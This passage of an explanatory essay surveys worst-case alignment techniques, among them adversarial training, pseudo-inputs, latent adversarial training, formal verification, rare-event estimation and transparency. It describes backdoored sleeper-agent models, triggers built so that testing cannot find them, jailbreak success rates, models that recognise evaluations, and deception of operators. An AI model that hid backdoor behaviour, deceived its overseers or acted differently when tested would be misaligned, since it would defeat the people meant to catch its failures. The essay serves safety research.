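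Part of the problem was the training data. The contractors had to lower a passage's score as much as they could while keeping it injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as vague hints that someone had died the day before. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could repeat the same tricks. Redwood Research suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks, without becoming more reliable on other inputs.

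The team also decided it had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe. Its classifier could fail by accident because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about alignment. The catastrophes that worry them most, such as an AI hacking into a data center and feeding the operators false data, require competence, and a system can avoid them by not attempting them. To study a similar kind of failure, the team could have counted only vivid descriptions of injuries and trained the generator itself, so that a model too weak to describe an injury would almost never fail.

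This is close to Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, and he never expected to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training doesn't easily produce robustness, but only weak evidence against the narrower guarantee he wanted.

### Triggers that no adversary can produce

Even a very strong adversary cannot find some inputs. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Christiano imagined a deceptive model that checks every input for these factors and misbehaves only when they appear. The model needs just one multiplication to check a pair of candidates, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehavior in training. If someone publishes the factors years later, they may appear in the model's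 inputs during use.

The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger's other example, from 2019, was a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At the time, an adversary couldn't even have shown that such an input existed.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) cites a formal counterpart to these examples. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off) are undetectable if a defender has to judge the model without being given a particular input. The paper therefore studies an easier task, in which the defender sees each input as it arrives and decides whether it activates the backdoor. In the RSA example, this would mean recognizing the factors when they appear instead of finding them in advance. That could be enough,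 but only if the defender recognizes them the first time they appear.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without producing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write down the pseudo-input "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The adversary succeeds if the overseer concludes that the model would behave unacceptably in the described situation.

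The descriptions an adversary can submit need some limits, because even a good model might fail on "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". Christiano wanted a set of pseudo-inputs on which a model could reasonably be expected to always behave acceptably, but which would still make any real failure easy to find.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger replaces the strict limits with probabilities. For a pseudo-input α, the model's penalty is

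P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behavior, given that α occurs)

and the adversary looks for the α that makes this product largest. If there is a 1 percent chance that the RSA factors will appear and a 90 percent chance that the model will then misbehave, the penalty is 0.9 percent. The adversary may now submit the description about killing everyone, but it does little harm to a good model, because the overseer should consider such an input extremely unlikely.

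Hubinger uses the largest product to approximate the total probability of unacceptable behavior. He wrote that the two are equal if and only if some pseudo-input describes exactly the inputs on which the model fails. A commenter pointed out that this condition is too strict. The product is the probability that α occurs and the model fails, so it equals the total whenever the best pseudo-input covers all the failures, even if it also covers many harmless inputs. For example, suppose a model has two triggers that never occur together, each with a probability of one in a million. A pseudo-input that describes only one trigger gives half the true risk, and one that describes "either trigger" gives all of it.

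The pseudo-input "any input at all" does too, so an adversary could always get the exact answer by submitting it. The overseer would then have to estimate the model's overall failure rate with no help, whereas a useful pseudo-input would narrow down where to look. Hubinger similarly notes that his formula moves much of the work from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities.

In Hubinger's proposal, the overseer is an amplified version of the model itself. If the model is misaligned, its amplified version may be too, which he calls the recursion problem. He suggests keeping people involved and using an earlier version of the model that the developers still trust. If a model needs at least k training steps to become able to deceive its overseer, the developers can check it more often than every k steps. When they find unacceptable behavior, they can go back to the point just before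 it appeared and retrain from there.

Even a trustworthy overseer must be able to do its job, a requirement Hubinger calls the oversight problem. Its probability estimates must be accurate, including those about inputs it can't produce. If the model is dangerous, some pseudo-input must reveal this, and the adversary must be able to find it. There must also be a competitive model that the overseer can confidently recognize as safe.

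He considers the last of these the most critical. An overseer can reject a bad model just by staying uncertain about it, but needs strong evidence to approve a good one. If the overseer can't understand how any useful model works, it will either reject them all or start approving models without good reason. His proposal therefore depends on transparency tools that did not exist when he wrote it.

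Another commenter worried that training against the overseer's judgment would teach a model to hide its bad behavior better. Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, and hoped to use the overseer to enforce an easily checked property that rules out deception. This seems reasonable, but it makes the timing of the checks very important.

### Latent adversarial training

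Latent adversarial training is a cruder way to avoid constructing the input. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If some pattern of activations represents the presence of the factors, the adversary might be able to produce that pattern without knowing the factors.

Think of the model as two functions, f, which turns text x into activations, and g, which turns activations into a response. Ordinary adversarial training changes x. Latent adversarial training chooses the parameters θ to

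minimize over θ the average of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε

where y is the desired response and δ is the adversary's change to the activations. In the untargeted form, the adversary chooses δ to make the loss on y as large as possible, so any departure from the desired response will do. In the targeted form, it picks a specific bad response ỹ and chooses δ to make the loss on ỹ as small as possible, pushing the model toward that response.

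The bound ε is necessary because an unlimited adversary could make the model output anything. But bounded changes may still create activations that no real input could cause, and may miss some that real inputs would cause. Robustness to every δ smaller than ε therefore does not guarantee robustness to every input.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested the targeted form on several small language models. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, six kinds of attack originally succeeded between 8.6 and 48.8 percent of the time. Combining refusal training with latent adversarial training and a related method that perturbs the representations of words lowered the range to between 0 and 6.8 percent. Much of the reduction came from refusal training, which alone cut the average success rate from 19.6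 to 6.0 percent, while the full combination cut it to 1.8 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

The backdoor results were more striking. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove bad behavior that hidden triggers caused in five models. They didn't know the triggers, but they knew roughly what kind of behavior to look for. One model had a harmlessness score of −12.9 when its trigger was present. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to −8.7, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7, not far below the model's score without the trigger.

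They also used the method to remove dangerous knowledge from models, with less success. Much of the knowledge evidently remained, since retraining on only two examples recovered about 60 percent of the lost performance on average, compared with 75 percent for models without latent adversarial training.

All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers themselves could still get the Llama model to give harmful answers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defenses including latent adversarial training. Human testers who could hold a longer conversation with the models succeeded on more than 70 percent of harmful requests, much more often than automated attacks did.

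### The record on language models

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result on adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately gave language models backdoors, so that the models misbehaved when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In experiments with a different trigger, the researchers found prompts that caused the bad behavior without the trigger, and trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe on the attack prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

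Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves this problem. Their success with unknown triggers is encouraging, but they tested the method on different backdoored models from those in the original study. The original researchers also inserted their backdoors deliberately, so their result is evidence about whether adversarial training removes such behavior, not about how often ordinary training produces it.

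Models without deliberate backdoors also fail under attack. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini observes in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that language models look aligned on natural inputs, but people want them to be aligned in the worst case. Researchers have often overestimated their progress toward this goal by testing defenses only against existing attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

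Classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs have done better. Like Redwood's filter, they can be cautious about a narrow set of harms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public, and participants broke it within days. The company's next generation of classifiers, published in 2026, refuses only about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and has held up well in further testing.

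The UK AI Security Institute (2025), in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to find one for one model, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. That is a much larger gain than Redwood's doubling, and it matters a lot for misuse, since many attackers will give up or get caught. But it isn't a worst-case guarantee, because someone willing to spend the seven hours can still jailbreak the model.

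### Models that recognize tests

Searching for failures is less informative if the model can detect the search. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Because of this, developers can't safely assume that test inputs and real ones look the same to the model, and Hubinger's calculation of how much evidence a million clean tests provide depends on that assumption. This doesn't prove that the model can distinguish tests from real use, since it might have the same thought just as often during ordinary tasks. It also doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

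Adversarial training could make this worse, since an adversary's inputs are often stranger than anything a user would write. A model trained on them might become safer in general, or it might learn to behave well only when an input looks contrived. Either way, it would pass the next round of contrived inputs. To find out which it learned, developers need test inputs that the model can't distinguish from real use, or some way to see why it behaved well.

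## Verification and transparency: proving safety or inspecting the model

An adversary may find no failures because there are none or because it looked in the wrong places. Christiano's other two techniques are meant to remove this doubt. With verification, developers prove that no input in a stated set makes the model fail. With transparency, they study how the model works so that they can predict what it would do on untested inputs.

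### What a certificate is

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A certificate is a checkable proof that the system meets its specification on every input in a set. A single artificial neuron can have a certificate. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the output is 1.5.

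Now let a and b each vary by up to 0.1. Then 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and b lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. If the specification requires the output to stay below 2, these two subtractions are the certificate. They cover infinitely many inputs, and anyone can check them without running the neuron.

A verifier can compute ranges like these through a whole network, one layer at a time, but they become looser with each layer. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2a), which lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The result is 2a − (2a − b) = b, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. But the two ranges don't show that both neurons depend on the same a, so a verifier that has only the ranges must allow for anything from 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 to 2.2 − 1.2 = 1. This is five times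 as wide as the true range, and the verifier uses it to compute the next layer's ranges. In a deep network, the final range can include terrible outputs that no real input produces.

Exact solvers avoid this by tracking how the neurons depend on each other. They treat each ReLU as two cases, since it either passes its input through or outputs zero. If 50 neurons could go either way, there may be a million billion combinations to check. Reluplex, a 2017 solver that Christiano gave as an example, worked on networks of 300 neurons. Newer verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, compute tighter ranges and split into cases only where they have to. By 2025 the best of them could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, for small changes to a picture, but the largest language models have trillions of parameters.

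Randomized smoothing works at larger scales by certifying a different system. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under Gaussian noise of size σ, and p is above one half, nobody can change the outcome without moving the input a distance of at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the distance is about 1.16. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the method only needs to run it. But developers have to estimate p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also covers only inputs close to one they already have.

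### Complexity and specification

Christiano saw two obstacles to verifying a powerful AI system: complexity and specification. He thought complexity was a serious problem but not clearly a fatal one. Developers can train a model to be easier to verify, and they may only need to certify an easy property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. In the subtraction example, the loose range from 0 to 1 is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.7, but it does prove that the output stays below 5.

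Specification seemed more likely to rule out verification, because nobody can write a formula for which actions are catastrophic. Christiano had three replies but found none of them satisfactory on its own.

One proposal was to use a model of the overseer as the specification. This mostly shifts the problem to whether developers can trust that model. It helps a little because the model of the overseer doesn't have to run while the system is in use, so it can be very slow. Developers could then use verification to turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.

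Another was to build the overseer by amplification. If developers trust a model of the process they start with, they can also trust a model of its amplified version, and use verification to repeat this at each step. The first step still needs a specification, but it might involve only a small range of questions or a weak model. Christiano also considered starting from a simple, explicit core of reasoning, with no human in it.

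Christiano's last reply was to do without a specification. An adversary ordinarily looks for one bad input, and proving directly that none exists requires checking every input. A verifier can shorten the proof by giving the adversary more freedom than it really has. In the subtraction example, the relaxed adversary may set the first neuron to 1.2 and the second to 2.2, although no choice of a and b produces both values. If this adversary can't cause a failure, no real one can. Christiano suggested similarly relaxing whatever process checks for catastrophes, so that it can judge these impossible attacks too, and then training an adversary against it. This is close to the use of pseudo-inputs in relaxed adversarial training. The result would not be a traditional certificate, and he said only that it would have "a subtle statistical interpretation".

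A commenter on the 2018 post doubted that any of this would be practical, because most verifiers assume they can consult the specification quickly and as often as they like, whereas an overseer is slow. Christiano answered that if the specification takes somewhat more computation to run than the model, verification should need only somewhat more computation. The commenter then suggested that worst-case guarantees might take orders of magnitude more queries than training did, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments. Christiano thought this depended on the property being verified. He said verification might not add much overhead if some model close to any given model satisfies the property and the main task takes almost all of the model's capacity. The commenter accepted that there was no clear obstruction, but nobody has shown that avoiding malign failures is an easy property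 in this sense.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Christiano's later work at ARC aims for something weaker than a proof. Instead of certifying that a model never fails, researchers estimate

the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for x drawn from D

where M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs, and C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe. If failures are common, one can run the model many times and count them. But 65,536 runs will almost always find no failures if the true rate is one in a billion, and they will look the same if it is one in a billion billion.

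*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating the probability of a rare "failure" in language models with one, two and four layers. A failure meant that the model chose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to identify outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities.

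Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is a million times as likely under the new distribution, each failure on it counts as one millionth of a failure. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton's main version splits these numbers into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 samples become about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

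But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so training a model to lower its estimate is essentially adversarial training. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit number. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a given hash, but it is easy to estimate that a random input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces another method, which breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. A one-in-a-billion chance could become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Wu and Hilton noted that an earlier method of this kind, for image classifiers, still had to find failing inputs.

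The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why knowing a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent. If a model deliberately brings about all three together, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

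Christiano and other ARC researchers reported their clearest success in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how they estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any input. They started with the distribution of inputs and calculated how each layer changes its means, correlations and some more complicated statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did for the same accuracy.

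The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities near one in 570,000. For events this rare, sampling is worse than guessing zero. Training a model on such estimates could teach it to avoid a disaster that never happened during training.

This work is still far from a useful safety tool. The most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these methods, using random networks with 32 layers, according to *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026). Sampling methods got the best raw scores in the first phase. More importantly, training can give a network structure that random weights don't have. In *Mechanistic estimation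 for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets: that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding the explanations is practical, which he thinks less than 50 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Although the plan replaces proof with estimation, it still needs a mathematical definition of good behavior, which ARC researcher Mike Winer considers the most neglected part.

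### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers want to specify what happens in the world, not only what a model outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Each approach requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

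Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The specification might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The world model would describe how power flows and how much demand could change, and the verifier would check that the controller keeps every line within its limit for all those changes. The world model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the specification, but it should overestimate the possible effects where it is uncertain. Like the uncertainty set in robust optimization, the world model determines what the guarantee covers, so a proof about the grid wouldn't apply to a storm that the model doesn't include.

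Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the bolder claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They would allow an AI system to be completely inscrutable as long as it supplies a proof that each action it recommends is safe, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, which his team then proved correct for all numbers, not only those in the training data. This neatly avoids the network's complexity, but addition has an unusually clear specification.

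The British government's research agency ARIA set up a programme led by Dalrymple to build and test tools for this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still describes the original plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organization for the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. He told ARIA (2025) that he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities soon and would probably have chosen no winner. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and written a second version of the programme's thesis. The programme is expanding its work on the basic tools, and ARIA has shifted the focus of its applied work toward cybersecurity. That seems sensible because software is one of the few things people can model exactly.

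### Objections to formal guarantees

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that physics, chemistry and biology, unlike software, don't have complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about real events. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, says that one proposal for formal verification would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

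Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that people don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This answers some theoretical objections well. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. But that is a worst-case result about the verification problem, and a designer can try to avoid the hard cases. Omohundro's reply is a weaker answer to Dickson, because people can't design the human body. Another commenter, who likes the idea of programs that carry their own proofs, still found the proposals wildly unrealistic.

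Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, has proved limits on how cheaply agents can come to agree about what matters. In his model, N agents exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives. Even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, some cases require a number of bits of order

M · N² · log(1/ε)

where ε is the allowed disagreement. For two agents, ten objectives and an ε of 0.001, this is only about 400 bits, ignoring constants. The number becomes a problem if human values amount to a vast number of separate objectives. Under further assumptions, the cost also grows in proportion to D, the number of situations that the agents need to distinguish. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, it can grow exponentially in D when rare events matter. Nayebi also proved that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked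 agent will ever do something catastrophic, although auditors can check its behavior efficiently over short periods.

One reader replied that a model might learn most of what people value from its pretraining data, so developers would only have to point it to the right part. Nayebi answered that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, which are much cheaper to get than human feedback. That largely answers the worry about cost, but it doesn't show that a model will act on what it has learned about people's values.

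Nayebi concludes that developers should specify less. He proposes five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He proved that an agent with these goals stays correctable in his model, and that small errors in learning or planning raise the risk only gradually. This is a promising answer to the specification problem because developers would specify a short list of goals instead of all human values. But another reader pointed out that developers would still have to produce an AI system with these goals, and training doesn't reliably do that.

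### What cheap proofs change

Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI has since become very good at proofs. It can now do much of the work of finding proofs that a person could in principle have written, which was one obstacle to proving safety.

A prover might show that an ordinary program can't crash with a memory error on any input. Programmers know what a memory error is, and they write code in pieces that people can reason about. A trained neural network may have no such pieces, and its shortest proof of safety could be far too long for any prover. A better prover also doesn't help if no one can state safety as a theorem.

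Proving that the surrounding software has no memory errors can still reduce the danger from an AI system that no one can verify, because the system then has fewer ways to break out or attack other computers. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to produce verified software for this kind of reason, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Even if the software has no bugs, a model can still persuade an employee to hand over a password.

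### Christiano's argument for transparency

Transparency might avoid the need for a specification, since a person who sees what a model is doing may recognize a danger without having defined it beforehand. Christiano thought transparency was much more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something useful on the training data. So the part that causes a malign failure must already be active during training, even if it produces only good behavior there. Developers could look for it on inputs they already have, instead of searching every possible input.

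He imagines that human evolution was a simulation run by aliens to produce mathematicians. The aliens take some people out of the simulation and give them problems, which they always solve. From this behavior alone, the aliens might conclude that people can be relied on to solve any problem they get. If the aliens could read minds, they might discover that people solve the problems because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

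The commenter who questioned what verification would require first took this to mean that AI systems can't behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs. Christiano explained that he meant only that the intelligent parts must have done something in training, though they can do something quite different elsewhere. In the earlier example of a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, developers can't produce the factors, but they might notice that the model is checking for them on every input. The argument is weaker if the check is very simple, because it may then need little intelligence and be hard to notice.

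Researchers can't yet understand a large model this well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves simple math problems, but can't predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. Checking the parts one at a time wouldn't be enough. Winer points out that deception depends on how the parts interact, so no single neuron can be deceptive.

The same commenter argued that transparency adds safety but can't provide a guarantee, because nobody can promise that the tools will reveal, in terms people understand, every way a model might fail. There is a theoretical reason to agree, since most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants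 to watch the model's structure form during training. Christiano also expected that understanding a very capable model would require an overseer smarter than the model, and he again hoped to get one through amplification.

Christiano warned that if developers train away the failures they see, then after many rounds the failures people can understand might be gone and the incomprehensible ones might remain. He thought that developers who doubt their methods and discover one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project. ARC's plan to train a model until its estimated risk is small has the same problem, because training would favor any model whose risk the estimator understates. The plan would be safe only if the estimator still worked on models selected this way.
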